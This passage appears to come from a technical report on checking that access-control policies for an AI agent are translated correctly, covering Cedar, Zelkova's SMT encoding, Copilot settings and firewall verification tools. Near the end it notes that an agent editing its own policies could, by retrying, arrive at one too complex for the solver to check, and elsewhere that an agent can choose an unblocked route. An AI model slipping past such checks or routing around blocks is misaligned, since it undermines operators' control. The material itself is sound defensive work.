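A rule could be translated wrongly even when the grammar seemed able to express it. The Gatekeeper library comes with sample requests and the expected verdict for each, and the prototype's verdicts at first matched on 37 of 42. All five mismatches involved exemptions. The intended rule was to refuse any request with a privileged container whose image is not exempt. Brain API could only check the exemption once for the whole request, so it could not tie the exemption to the privileged container. After Chernov allowed conditions on individual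 items, all 42 verdicts matched, 19 of them approvals and 23 refusals. Chernov had not noticed the flaw by inspection, and it was found because someone else had written the expected verdicts.

Chernov next tried the example policies published with Cedar, which exposed three more defects:

- **Default-allow.** Brain API allowed whatever no rule refused, so permissions had no effect. Chernov calls the likely result a "silent and total inversion of intent". "Total" is a little strong, since prohibitions would still have worked, but a policy made up only of permissions would have allowed everything.
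- **One condition per rule.** Even the simplest Cedar rule of this kind combines a principal, an action and a resource. Chernov changed the grammar to accept a list of conditions.
- **No comparison between entities.** Brain API could not check, for instance, whether the person asking is the document's owner. This blocked 24 of the 35 policy statements. Chernov left it unfixed, because it would have required a full expression language.

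Only 8 of the 35 statements fit the extended grammar. For an example about a streaming service, Chernov generated requests for all 81 combinations of user, action and resource in the example's data, and compared the prototype's decisions with those of Cedar's command-line tool. They agreed on 78. In the other three, the prototype refused a request that Cedar allowed, because the permission depended on a time condition that Chernov could not express.

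The total overstates the translation's accuracy because Cedar refused 71 of the 81 requests, and a translation that refused everything would have agreed on all 71. Chernov therefore reports separately on the ten requests that Cedar allowed, of which the prototype got seven right. More importantly, these tests do not prove that the translation never grants unintended access. The prototype allowed nothing that Cedar refused, but the 81 requests cover one fixed set of users and titles, and a different user or resource could still reveal an unintended grant. Chernov also translated the policies by hand, so the results reflect the rule grammar and one person's care more than the reliability of an automatic translator.

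Languages designed for access control can differ just as much. OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, stores permissions as relations between users and objects, so a request doesn't have to include that data. A translator could express "files under /reports/" in OpenFGA by recording which folder each file belongs to. The translated policy would then match the original only while someone keeps those records up to date. If a new payroll file is recorded as belonging to /reports/ but not to the payroll folder, the permission covers it but the prohibition doesn't.

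The security firm Trail of Bits compared Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA in 2024. According to Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, AWS commissioned the work to identify threats common to policy languages and the language features that mitigate them. A forum post, *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, describes the method: Trail of Bits defined a generic system that uses a policy language, listed threats to it, and assessed how well each language dealt with them. Such a comparison can help an engineer choose a target language, although AWS created Cedar and so had an interest in the outcome. It can't show whether a particular translated policy allows the same requests as the original.

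### Settings that have no effect

A rule can also be correct and still never apply. Copilot's command-line client accepts a list of blocked network hosts from some sources but not from others:

```
device settings:      "blockedHosts": ["other.com"]   supported
server-managed file:  "blockedHosts": ["other.com"]   not supported
```

On September 25, 2026, GitHub released a validator for its managed settings files, which are written in JSON. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's reason: malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced." A stray comma is enough to make a JSON file malformed. If the policy engine ignores a prohibition, the policy can allow more than intended, whereas ignoring a permission only makes it stricter. If the engine rejects the whole file, it loses both kinds of rule, and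 what the agent can do depends on the engine's default.

GitHub has made some of these failures safe. One Copilot setting controls bypass mode, in which the agent runs commands and reads files without asking. If the command-line client doesn't recognize the setting's value, it turns bypass mode off. But when a server-managed policy requires a sandbox on a machine that can't provide one, the client may continue without it unless the administrator has also set `failIfUnavailable`. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* also warns that, when a company distributes the policy as a file, machines that don't receive it are not restricted.

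A check for malformed or unsupported settings cannot detect a change of meaning. For example, `Read(/reports/**)` is well-formed and supported, but it refers to the wrong folder. Convective advises engineers to start a fresh session after every change, look at which rules the agent's software has loaded, and run a script that attempts forbidden actions. A formal checker should also work from the loaded rules, because a proof about the settings file might not hold if the software had discarded one of its rules.

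### What a translator can do when a rule does not fit

If the target language cannot express a rule, the translator can refuse to compile the policy, compile a stricter one, or leave part of the rule to another enforcement point.

**Refusing** is the simplest option to get right, but the agent may have to stop until someone rewrites the policy. If an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable` and makes sandboxing compulsory, GitHub Copilot blocks all model and tool use when it cannot validate, compile or enforce the sandbox policy. A compiler can safely skip a difficult 'allow' rule and compile the rest, but if the difficult rule is a prohibition, it has to refuse the whole policy, because skipping the payroll prohibition would leave the folder open.

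**Narrowing** means shrinking permissions or enlarging prohibitions until the target can express them. Linux's Landlock can grant access to everything beneath a folder but cannot then exclude a subfolder, so it cannot directly express "/reports/ except /reports/payroll/". A translator could instead grant access to each file and folder now in /reports/ except payroll, but Reporter then cannot read a new report saved directly in /reports/ until the translator runs again and the agent restarts. For mail, the simple network proxy can only block the mail server altogether, so Reporter loses a whole task. Mondl and colleagues warn that when policies are too narrow for an agent to be useful, developers may disable the protections entirely.

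**Splitting** the policy across enforcement points can preserve all of it. The tool gateway checks mail recipients, and the operating system protects the payroll folder even from shell commands. The proof is harder, since the checker has to treat the enforcement points as one system. Engineers also have to update them together, or a new gateway policy may run for a while alongside an old sandbox policy.

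The routing can depend on the operating system. Copilot's command-line client enforces its host rules through a local proxy. According to GitHub, the sandbox on macOS and Linux stops programs from bypassing the proxy with direct connections, but on Windows it relies on programs to respect the proxy settings. The same split policy could therefore confine an agent on macOS but let it bypass the host rules on Windows.

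For Reporter, splitting is worth the trouble, since every recipient is already visible to the gateway and every file to the kernel. Narrowing is a reasonable fallback where nobody can establish the routes, provided that the author learns what the narrower policy no longer allows. An inclusion check won't reveal this, so the translator should also run the check in the other direction and show the author a lost request, such as the email to Alice.

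## Turning policies into formulas a solver can decide

Reporter could ask to read any path, so no list of test requests can cover everything a compiled policy might allow. A checker can cover every possible request by turning each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It then uses an SMT solver to find out whether any request satisfies the compiled policy's formula but not the source policy's.

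### What an SMT solver does

An SMT solver decides whether any values can make a formula true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An ordinary satisfiability solver handles variables that are either true or false. An SMT solver adds theories, which are rules for reasoning about strings, integers, binary numbers and other data. Here are two small formulas about a path:

```
1.  path starts with "/reports/"  and  path ends with ".pdf"
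2.  path starts with "/reports/"  and  path = "/etc/passwd"
```

For formula 1, the solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) and values that satisfy the formula, called a model, such as path = "/reports/q1.pdf". For formula 2, it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) without trying every string, because the two conditions conflict at the path's second character. On harder formulas, it may return "unknown" or run out of time.

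To prove that a property always holds, the checker gives the solver the property's negation. If the negation is unsatisfiable, no request violates the property. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns a model, a set of values that an engineer can read as a counterexample. Cedar's analyzer works this way, as Torlak explains in a 2024 talk on the language.

### How Zelkova encodes a policy

Zelkova, AWS's analyzer for IAM policies, represents a request with a variable p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, plus variables for any conditions. Backes and colleagues turn each statement of a policy into one formula:

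```
statement =  p is one of the listed principals
        and  a is one of the listed actions
        and  r is one of the listed resources
        and  every condition holds
```

They then combine the statements:

```
policy =  (some Allow statement matches)
     and not (some Deny statement matches)
```

Both of IAM's conventions follow from this formula. If no Allow statement matches, the first half is false and the policy denies the request, which is default-deny. If a Deny statement matches, the second half is false and the policy denies the request even if an Allow statement also matches, which is deny-overrides.

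Conditions need a little more care because a request may lack the field that a condition tests. Zelkova adds a true-or-false variable that records whether the field is present. Backes and colleagues show why this matters with two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send messages, provided that the messages come from a source called `mytopic`, but they use different operators:

```
ArnEquals:               source is present  and      source = mytopic
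ForAllValues:ArnEquals:  source is present  implies  source = mytopic
```

An "implies" formula is true whenever its first part is false, so a request without a source satisfies the second condition. That policy lets anybody write to the queue, and Zelkova's built-in check for public access flags it.

The paper's general formula for conditions requires the field to be present, which is right for `StringEquals`. `StringNotEquals` also holds when the field is missing, so a checker needs a separate formula for it.

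### The students and the exam

The paper's exam example takes only a few lines in this form. Policy X lists the access the course needs, while Policy Y allows access to the whole course folder, cs240, and then denies students the answers.

```
X0:  a = getObject  and  p = students  and  r = cs240/Exam.pdf
X1:  a = getObject  and  p = tas
       and  (r = cs240/Exam.pdf  or  r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
X  =  X0 or X1

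Y0:  a = getObject  and  r matches cs240/*
Y1:  a = getObject  and  p = students  and  r = cs240/Answer.pdf
Y  =  Y0 and not Y1
```

To check that Y grants everything X grants, Zelkova checks whether any request can satisfy "X and not Y". Any request that satisfies X reads a file in cs240, so it also satisfies Y0. Y could then refuse it only through Y1, which applies only when a student reads the answers. X0 covers only the exam and X1 covers only teaching assistants, so no request that satisfies either one can satisfy Y1. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and Y grants everything X grants.

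The reverse formula, "Y and not X", has many solutions:

| Principal | File | Why Y allows it |
|---|---|---|
| students | cs240/ClassRoster.pdf | Y1 covers only the answers |
| a stranger | cs240/Exam.pdf | Y0 doesn't restrict the principal |
| a stranger | cs240/Answer.pdf | Y1 covers only students |

Strangers therefore have more access to the answers than the students do. An engineer who checked only that everyone in the course could do their work would have approved the policy.

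An administrator can catch this without a complete list like X. Suppose the university wants to allow file reads only from its own network. The administrator can write a policy that allows `getObject` from that network and every other action from anywhere, then check that Y allows nothing that this policy forbids. Including the other actions keeps the check from failing over actions unrelated to the requirement. Y fails because it also allows reads from outside the network.

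### Wildcards, letter case and network addresses

The formula for Y0 contains "matches", which the encoder still has to express in the solver's language. For patterns with one or two stars, Zelkova uses simple string constraints:

| Pattern | Constraints |
|---|---|
| `cs240/*` | starts with `cs240/` |
| `cs2*/Exam*` | starts with `cs2`, contains `/Exam` |
| `cs2*/*Exam` | starts with `cs2`, contains `/`, ends with `Exam` |

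These constraints can accept strings that a pattern doesn't match when parts of the pattern overlap. The pattern `ab*bc` becomes "starts with ab and ends with bc". The string `abc` meets both conditions because its single b counts toward each, but the pattern needs two b's, so Zelkova adds the constraint that the string is not `abc`.

The same error could affect the check on Reporter's policy. Suppose a rule forbids reading `/reports/*/may`. The path `/reports/may` starts with `/reports/` and ends with `/may`, but those two parts share a slash, so the rule doesn't match it. A checker without the extra constraint would treat the file as forbidden even though the policy engine would let Reporter read it, so the check could pass despite an unintended grant.

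With more stars, the simple constraints also lose the order of the parts. For `a*b*c*d`, they would require a string that starts with `a`, contains `b`, contains `c` and ends with `d`. The string `acbd` satisfies all four but doesn't match the pattern, because `c` comes before `b`. Zelkova uses regular expressions, which preserve the order, for these patterns and for any pattern with the single-character wildcard `?`.

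Letter case causes trouble when one policy tests the same field in two ways. If every test ignores case, Zelkova converts the comparison values to lowercase. But suppose one condition requires exactly `UpLoads` and another requires `Uploads` in any mix of cases. Converting only the second value would require the field to equal both `UpLoads` and `uploads`, which is impossible, although a real request with `UpLoads` passes both tests. Zelkova instead turns the second condition into a regular expression that accepts either case of each letter:

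```
[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]
```

For network addresses, Zelkova uses bit vectors, which are binary numbers of a fixed length. The range 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33.0. A bitwise "and" sets the remaining bits to zero, and the formula compares the result with the start of the range:

```
11.22.33.0/24:   (ip & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100
11.22.0.0/16:    (ip & 0xFFFF0000) = 0x0B160000
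```

In hexadecimal, 11, 22 and 33 are 0B, 16 and 21. Any address that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so the solver can prove that a rule for the smaller range stays within a rule for the larger one.

### The worst case and the usual case

Wildcards make the problem Zelkova solves PSPACE-complete. Every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the input grows, so a solver could run indefinitely on some short policies. Most policies people write are much easier. In 2018, Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on a million randomly selected questions from its users. It answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formulas.

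Solvers can fail on questions that look simple. Two general solvers, Z3 and CVC4, both failed to answer whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that there is none, because the first pattern only adds a requirement to the second. Backes and colleagues also found that a small change to a formula could turn a question the solvers answered quickly into one they never finished.

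AWS therefore ran several solvers on each question and used the first answer. One was its own extension of Z3, which turns regular expressions into automata (simple machines that read a string one character at a time). Among a million satisfiable questions, this extension was the fastest solver on only 525, but the other two often never finished on those questions. Zelkova was already answering millions of questions a day, so even this small fraction affected many users.

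By 2026, AWS was using Zelkova a billion times a day, according to Torlak. The 2018 timing shows that this kind of analysis is fast enough to run on every change to a cloud policy, but an agent's policy with many wildcards in its file paths or web addresses could be harder to analyze.

### When several policies apply

A request on AWS often falls under more than one policy, such as one attached to an agent's role and another attached to the files the agent is trying to access. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that analyzing each policy separately and combining the answers with "and" and "or" gives wrong results.

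In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read from a storage bucket called Photo in account 222.

| Case | Policy on Ace | Policy on Photo | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | allows account 111 | refuse |
| B | allows reading Photo | none | refuse |
| C | allows reading Photo | allows account 111 | allow |

In case C, the owner of Photo has trusted account 111, and that account has passed the permission on to Ace. But Photo's policy doesn't name Ace, so a checker that tests that policy with Ace as the principal gets a no, just as in case B. Ace's own policy allows the read in both cases. Checking the two policies separately therefore gives the same answers for B and C, and no way of combining those answers can allow the read in one case and refuse it in the other.

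The remedy is to test Photo's policy a second time with the whole account as the principal:

```
allow =  Ace's policy allows Ace
    and  (Photo's policy allows Ace
          or  Photo's policy allows account 111)
```

An explicit Deny in any of these three tests refuses the request before the formula applies. Barnett and colleagues built an analyzer that creates such formulas by combining Zelkova's formulas for single policies. It uses four solvers, and in a sample of a million requests, its median time was 182 milliseconds and it answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. On 3,819 requests from an Amazon security tool, it gave the same answers as the tool's hand-built method for merging policies but took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The security team switched to it anyway, partly because tests had shown that it matched AWS's real decisions.

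Another Amazon tool uses the analyzer before changing organization-wide access limits. It checks that the new limits block all access that should never be allowed, but none that applications need. An agent's operator could run both checks when the agent works in one account and its data belongs to another.

### Checking a translation of the Reporter policy

Zelkova compares IAM policies with each other, and Cedar's analyzer does the same for Cedar policies. Comparing a policy with its translation into another language requires an encoder for each language, and both encoders must use the same variables.

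For Reporter, the variables can be who is asking, the action, the path and the recipient. Three formulas describe the conditions in the source policy's first three lines. In the standard language for SMT solvers, they look like this:

```
(declare-const who String)
(declare-const act String)
(declare-const path String)
(declare-const to String)

(define-fun reports () Bool
  (and (= who "Reporter") (= act "read")
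       (str.prefixof "/reports/" path)))
(define-fun payroll () Bool
  (and (= act "read")
       (str.prefixof "/reports/payroll/" path)))
(define-fun mail () Bool
  (and (= who "Reporter") (= act "mail")
       (str.suffixof "@example.com" to)))
```

The source policy uses deny-overrides, so it has the same shape as Zelkova's formula. The faulty translation is the first-match list that keeps the rules in their written order. It becomes a chain of if-then-else tests, written `ite`:

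```
(define-fun source () Bool
  (and (or reports mail) (not payroll)))

(define-fun translation () Bool
  (ite reports true
    (ite payroll false
      (ite mail true false))))
```

The security check then takes two lines:

```
(assert (and translation (not source)))
(check-sat)
```

The answer is "sat", and the reason is easy to work out by hand. The translation allows only requests that satisfy `reports` or `mail`. The source refuses such a request only if it also satisfies `payroll`. A request can't satisfy both `mail` and `payroll`, because its action can't be both "mail" and "read". Any counterexample must therefore satisfy `reports` and `payroll`:

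```
who  = "Reporter"
act  = "read"
path = "/reports/payroll/may"
```

The solver may return a different path, perhaps just `/reports/payroll/`, since any string that starts that way works. The recipient can have any value because neither policy uses it for read requests.

To find lost permissions, the checker swaps the roles and tests "source and not translation". For this translation the answer is "unsat", so Reporter can still do everything its author meant it to do. Running both checks on four translations gives these results:

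| Translation | Allowed, but the source refuses | Refused, but the source allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in written order | read /reports/payroll/may | none |
| Payroll prohibition first | none | none |
| Prohibition first, mail rule missing | none | mail alice@example.com |
| Prohibition first, its star stops at a slash | read /reports/payroll/2026/may | none |

The second translation is equivalent to the source, and the two "unsat" answers prove it for every path and address, not just for the five test requests. In the fourth, the target language's star can't match past a slash, so the encoder represents the prohibition with a regular expression that excludes slashes:

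```
Cedar:    /reports/payroll/  followed by any characters
Target:   /reports/payroll/  followed by any characters except "/"
```

Both policies contain `/reports/payroll/*`, but their formulas differ because the engines differ. Later proofs and tests must still determine whether each encoder matches its engine.

If the languages use different terms, the effect mapping becomes another part of the formula. Amazon's storage service has objects with names like `reports/q1`, so the checker could add:

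```
(act = "read")  exactly when  (operation = "GetObject")
path = "/" followed by the object's name
```

The solver then looks for a real action that the storage policy allows and the source policy refuses. If the added lines leave out another operation that returns a file's contents, the check won't cover that operation.

### Why Cedar leaves features out

Some kinds of formula are undecidable, which means that no program can always reach a correct answer about them. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar to avoid these, and they also wanted its analysis to be sound and complete. A sound analysis misses no violations, and a complete one reports only real violations. Torlak describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete, so an IAM check may occasionally report a violation that could never happen.

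Cedar's policies can refer to groups, so their meaning depends on who belongs to which group. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the solver searches for both a request and data about the users and resources. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, an engineer rewrites the rules of a to-do application. The analysis finds that a user called Aaron can no longer list his own task lists, but only because the data puts him in the "interns" team.

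Groups also create a difficulty for the solver. Consider this condition:

```
Team::"A" in Team::"B"  &&  Team::"B" in Team::"A"
```

Cedar doesn't allow two different groups to contain each other. Unless the formula includes that restriction, the solver can return a false counterexample in which they do. The natural way to add the restriction is to write "for every team, the team is not inside itself", along with a similar rule for chains of groups. But these rules range over infinitely many possible teams, and adding them makes the problem undecidable. In practice, the solver times out or returns "unknown".

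Cedar has no loops, so a policy can't keep following links to new groups. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy can therefore look at only a finite number of users, groups and resources. Their encoder lists these and adds the restriction for each one separately. In the example, it needs to cover only teams A and B. On three sample applications, the analysis took 75.1 milliseconds on average to build and solve its formulas.

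The price is that some useful rules don't fit. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed a way to test every item in a list:

```
permit(principal, action, resource)
when { context.portNumbers.all? >= 8000 };
```

Cedar's developers accepted the proposal to let policies test the members of a list in November 2023, but rejected it in May 2024 after finding that even a revised version was not analyzable. They considered allowing comparisons only with fixed values, but weren't sure the feature would still be useful enough. The rejection matters because 45 of the 49 Kubernetes policies that Chernov tried to translate include a condition on the members of a list. An application could test the list and pass Cedar a single yes or no, but the proof would not cover that part of the rule.

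Dates were easier to adapt for the solver. *Datetime Extension* (apg and khieta, 2024) first proposed storing a date as a year, month, day and time. Torlak objected that the solver would need formulas for the length of each month and for leap years. Since Cedar lets authors put dates into sets, the encoder would also need formulas that quantify over every date in a set. The revised proposal stores a date as an integer number of milliseconds, so checking whether one date comes before another only requires comparing two integers.

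Reading a date from text is too complicated for the solver. Cedar's strict validator therefore requires authors to write dates in a policy as fixed text, which ordinary code converts to numbers before the analysis starts. The analysis represents a date that arrives with a request as an unknown number, which the solver can set to any value.

### Why Rego is harder

Rego gives authors more freedom. They can search nested data, define their own ways of combining rules and call library functions that, for example, follow a chain of group memberships of any length. Rego has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so someone has to tell a checker which of a policy's results the gateway treats as its decision.

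Cutler and colleagues argue that an analyzer for Rego would be difficult to build because Rego is based on Datalog, and the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable. This means no analyzer can determine, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether the two are equivalent. But many individual programs are easy to compare, and a Rego version of the Reporter policy needs only string tests, "and", "or" and "not".

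That makes the prospects better for compiled policies than for Rego in general. A translator can be limited to a small part of Rego, and a checker can reject any policy that goes outside it. If an engineer later adds a recursive search to the compiled policy by hand, the checker should reject the edit as unsupported rather than ignore the new rule and analyze the rest.

### When there is no answer

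Zelkova returns "unknown" if every solver runs out of time or if a policy contains something Zelkova can't encode. A deployment system should treat "unknown" in the security direction as a failed check. It can then leave an earlier version that passed in place or, for a new agent, withhold the permissions until someone resolves the problem.

An engineer can often still get an answer by allowing more time, trying another solver or checking each action separately. For example, Reporter's file rules don't affect its mail, so a difficult path pattern need not delay a decision about the mail rules. Replacing a pattern that has several stars with two or three simpler ones may also help, if the author approves the change.

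An "unknown" in the other direction is less serious, because the agent might lose a permission it needs but won't gain one. An operator could reasonably install the policy after testing the agent's main tasks, then restore any lost permissions they discover later.

Strictness can disrupt access under policies already in use. AWS's feature for blocking public access to storage treats a bucket as public if the analysis times out. This prevents a policy that is hard to analyze from exposing data, but it can also lock out legitimate users. If a new solver version times out on a policy that the old version handled, people might lose access even though nobody changed the policy. Operators should rerun their existing checks with the new version before upgrading, and keep the old version available for any that no longer finish.

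Treating a solver result of "unknown" as a failure matters more if an AI agent writes or edits the policies. An agent that tries many versions until one is accepted could end up with a policy too complicated for the solver, even without intending to avoid the check. If the system counted "unknown" as a pass, it would install that policy without any evidence that it was safe.

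## What firewall verification has shown

Firewall rules contain addresses and port numbers but no free text, so they are easier for a solver to check than rules about file paths, and researchers have been checking them for longer. Firewall administrators have the same translation problem as an agent's operator. A company may decide that outsiders can reach only its web server, and someone has to turn that into address and port rules for every device on the network, often in several vendors' languages.

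### A rule that never applies

Networks carry data in small units called packets. A packet filter reads a few fields at the front of each packet: the source and destination addresses, the port numbers (which usually indicate the service) and the protocol, such as TCP or UDP. Most filters then apply the first rule that matches. This list extends an example from Yuan, Mai and colleagues, in *FIREMAN*, a paper about an analysis tool of that name:

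```
1. accept  tcp  from 192.168.0.0/16  to any
2. deny    tcp  from 192.168.1.0/24  to any, port 3127
3. accept  udp  from 192.168.0.0/16  to any, port 53
4. deny    everything else
```

Rule 1 covers every address that starts with 192.168. The administrator added rule 2 to block a port that the MyDoom.A worm used as a back door, but rule 1 has already accepted the packets it was meant to block. Rule 2 is correct by itself, but it never applies. Yuan and colleagues call such a rule shadowed. Moving rule 2 to the top of the list fixes the problem.

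Several earlier rules can also shadow a later one together:

```
1. deny    tcp  from 10.1.1.0/25    to any
2. deny    tcp  from 10.1.1.128/25  to any
3. accept  tcp  from 10.1.1.0/24    to any
```

Each of the first two rules covers half of the addresses in the third rule. A tool that compares rules two at a time would not detect that the third rule can never accept anything.

### Errors in working firewalls

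Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University had access to some because he cofounded AlgoSec, which sells firewall analysis software. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets, and *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the survey on a larger sample.

| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
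|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 | 84 |
| Collected | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Products | Check Point | 54 Check Point, 30 Cisco PIX |
| Kinds of error counted | 12 | 36 |
| Errors in newer software versions | fewer | about the same |

In the first study, nine of the 12 errors each appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls let outsiders use any service on some part of the internal network, and a similar share allowed insecure connections to the firewall itself. Only one firewall had just one error.

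In the second study, 42% of firewalls let in Microsoft's file-sharing services, a common route for worms at the time. More than 60% had a rule that allowed any service to any destination, and more than 80% let over 256 addresses send email directly to the outside. The study used a different list of errors from the first, so its rates don't show whether firewalls got better or worse overall.

Wool also measured complexity. For a Check Point firewall, the second study multiplied the number of rules by the number of network connections and added the number of named groups and machines. For a Cisco firewall, it took the number of lines in the configuration file and subtracted 50 for standard text. The number of errors then roughly followed this formula:

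errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 errors, and one with a complexity of 10,000 about 22. Wool concludes that it is safer to add a small, separate firewall for a new part of the network than to extend the main one. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because Wool counted each kind of error at most once per firewall, and a longer list of rules has more chances to contain each kind even if its administrators are equally careful with each rule.

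In the first study, the average fell from 9.63 errors in older Check Point versions to 7.17 in newer ones. Wool attributes this to safer default settings, which affected several of the 12 errors, though customers who upgraded an existing rule set kept its old behavior. The effect disappeared in the second study because that study counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, and newer versions did nothing to prevent those errors.

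Wool's *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), a longer report on the second survey, describes one way such rules go wrong. If an administrator omits the port number from a Cisco PIX rule, the firewall applies the rule to all ports. A translator that drops a field can widen a permission in the same way.

The samples may overstate the problem, because the companies had sought an audit, perhaps after finding their rules hard to manage. A more basic limit is that Wool defined the errors as an outside auditor, using industry guidelines, without knowing what each company wanted. For example, letting 256 machines send email directly may suit a small company without its own mail server. Wool also would not have counted a rule that exposed a confidential database to the wrong department if it broke no general guideline. The studies therefore show how often firewalls allowed more than the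 guidelines recommend, but not how often the rules differed from what the companies intended.

### Following every packet through the list

FIREMAN can find a shadowed rule without knowing what the administrator wanted. It goes through the list in order and keeps track of the packets that earlier rules have accepted, the packets they have denied, and those that remain undecided. For the worm example, the steps are:

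| Rule | Undecided packets that it matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. accept TCP | all TCP from 192.168.* | accepted |
| 2. deny port 3127 | none | shadowed by rule 1 |
| 3. accept UDP port 53 | all such UDP from 192.168.* | accepted |
| 4. deny everything else | all that remain | denied |

The sets are far too large to list, so FIREMAN stores them as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram tests one bit of the packet at a time and ends in yes or no. For example, the ranges 128.0.0.0/8 and 192.0.0.0/8 start with the bytes 10000000 and 11000000. These differ only in the second bit, so a diagram covering both ranges skips that bit. If every diagram tests the bits in the same order, equal sets have identical diagrams, so the sets are easy to compare. FIREMAN checked an artificial list of 800 rules in under three seconds.

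Yuan and colleagues tried it on three real configurations:

| Configuration | Rules | Policy violations | Inconsistencies | Inefficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Cisco PIX | 249 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| University campus, BSD | 94 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second company, Cisco PIX | 36 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The 16 inconsistencies were probably all harmless. The administrator had accepted a type of diagnostic message for four machines, blocked some of those messages for the networks around them, and then accepted the rest. These rules overlap and conflict, but writing exceptions first is a normal way to use a first-match list. FIREMAN therefore warns about a partial overlap and reports an error only when a rule can never take effect.

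FIREMAN's most useful finding about intent came from the campus firewall. The administrator had written in a comment that the rules should deny all unroutable packets, those with addresses that no network on the internet was using. The rules blocked three well-known private ranges but let through others that were unallocated at the time, such as 2.0.0.0/8. FIREMAN found this gap by comparing the rules with the comment, which served as a source policy.

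Yuan and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete for their own definitions of misconfiguration. They acknowledge an "intention gap" in that the tool can detect that two rules conflict but can't determine which one the administrator wanted to take precedence.

FIREMAN also analyzes networks of firewalls. It takes the intersection of the sets of packets accepted by firewalls in series, and the union of those sets across alternative routes. In one example, traffic passes through one of two outer firewalls, W or X, and then one of two inner ones, Y or Z. W and Z block a certain kind of packet. An administrator who tested the routes W–Y and X–Z would find both secure, but the packets could still get in through X and Y if the network rerouted them. An agent with a choice of tools can choose an unblocked route itself.

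### Asking what an edit changes

Change-impact analysis compares the old and new versions of a policy and finds the requests they treat differently. The administrator only has to judge whether those differences are the changes they wanted, which requires less of them than writing a full statement of intent.

Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, in *The Margrave Tool for Firewall Analysis*, describe a tool that performs this analysis and answers other queries, such as which rule blocked a given packet. One of their examples, based on a real request for help in an online forum, has two firewalls in series. The outer firewall has a rule that lets a manager's computer, 192.168.1.2, browse the web, but the manager can't connect. Margrave shows why:

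```
packet leaves the manager's computer:  source 192.168.1.2
inner firewall rewrites the source:    source 10.1.1.1
outer firewall's rule expects:         source 192.168.1.2
```

Changing the rule to accept 10.1.1.1 would repair this, but it would also give web access to ordinary employees and contractors, because the inner firewall gives their packets the same address. A change-impact query reveals this before anyone installs the edit. Agent systems can have the same problem if a gateway uses its own credentials to call a service, because the service then can't distinguish one agent's requests from another's.

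Margrave also helped with rules that were too strict. In another forum case, a company's server could not browse the web because the firewall accepted incoming packets only on the ports for a few services. Replies to the server's own requests arrived on other ports, so the firewall dropped them. One proposed fix was to accept any packet sent from port 80, the usual web port. But attackers can choose the port they send from, so this would also let in packets that weren't replies. A safer fix is to have the firewall remember the server's requests and accept replies to them.

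The largest test used a company's working firewall with 1,108 rules. Margrave found that 900 of them never applied to any packet. Most of these were probably clutter, because an earlier rule made the same decision. But 270 were at least partly hidden by a rule with the opposite decision, and in each case the firewall may do something its administrator did not expect. The figures shocked the administrators. Finding all 900 rules took about 23 seconds, and a change-impact query took about three. Nelson and colleagues had converted the rules by hand from iptables, a Linux firewall, to Cisco's language, so the results also depend on their conversion.

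### Checking Azure's network rules

*Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that Microsoft has used a solver-based tool called SecGuru since 2013 to check its cloud network, Azure. SecGuru has to handle two conventions because Azure's routers use first-match, while the filters on the machines that host customers' software use deny-overrides (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016, *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*).

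For a first-match list, SecGuru's formula has the same meaning as the if-then-else chain for Reporter but uses only "and", "or" and "not". It starts with "false" at the bottom of the list and applies one of two steps for each rule r:

```
accept rule:  r or (the formula for the rules below)
deny rule:    not r and (the formula for the rules below)
```

Let r1, r2 and r3 stand for the conditions of the first three rules in the worm example. The original list and the corrected one become:

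```
original:   r1 or (not r2 and r3)
corrected:  not r2 and (r1 or r3)
```

In the original, "not r2" makes no difference, because r2 covers only TCP packets and r3 only UDP packets. The formula reduces to "r1 or r3", which omits the worm rule. The packets that the original accepts and the corrected version denies are exactly those that satisfy r2. The corrected version accepts no packets that the original denies.

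A solver would normally return one such packet as a counterexample. That may not tell an administrator how large the problem is, and listing every packet is hopeless. Rule 2 covers 256 source addresses, 65,536 source ports and about 4 billion destinations, or roughly 72 quadrillion combinations. SecGuru instead starts from one packet and widens the range of each field for as long as every packet in the range belongs to the difference. Here it would report a single block:

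```
source:            192.168.1.0 to 192.168.1.255
source port:       any
destination:       any
destination port:  3127
protocol:          TCP
```

It then excludes that block and runs the solver again to find another packet, repeating until there are none left. A more elaborate version lets a field contain several separate ranges, which shortens the report further. On Azure's real policies, most of which had a few hundred to a few thousand rules, finding and summarizing the differences took a few seconds. In the worst artificial case, two unrelated lists of 15,000 rules, it took about an hour.

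Microsoft's engineers also write contracts, each describing traffic that a device must allow or deny. SecGuru checks a proposed change against the contracts before installation. It keeps checking the devices afterwards, because engineers sometimes alter rules while fixing an urgent problem and leave the alterations in place.

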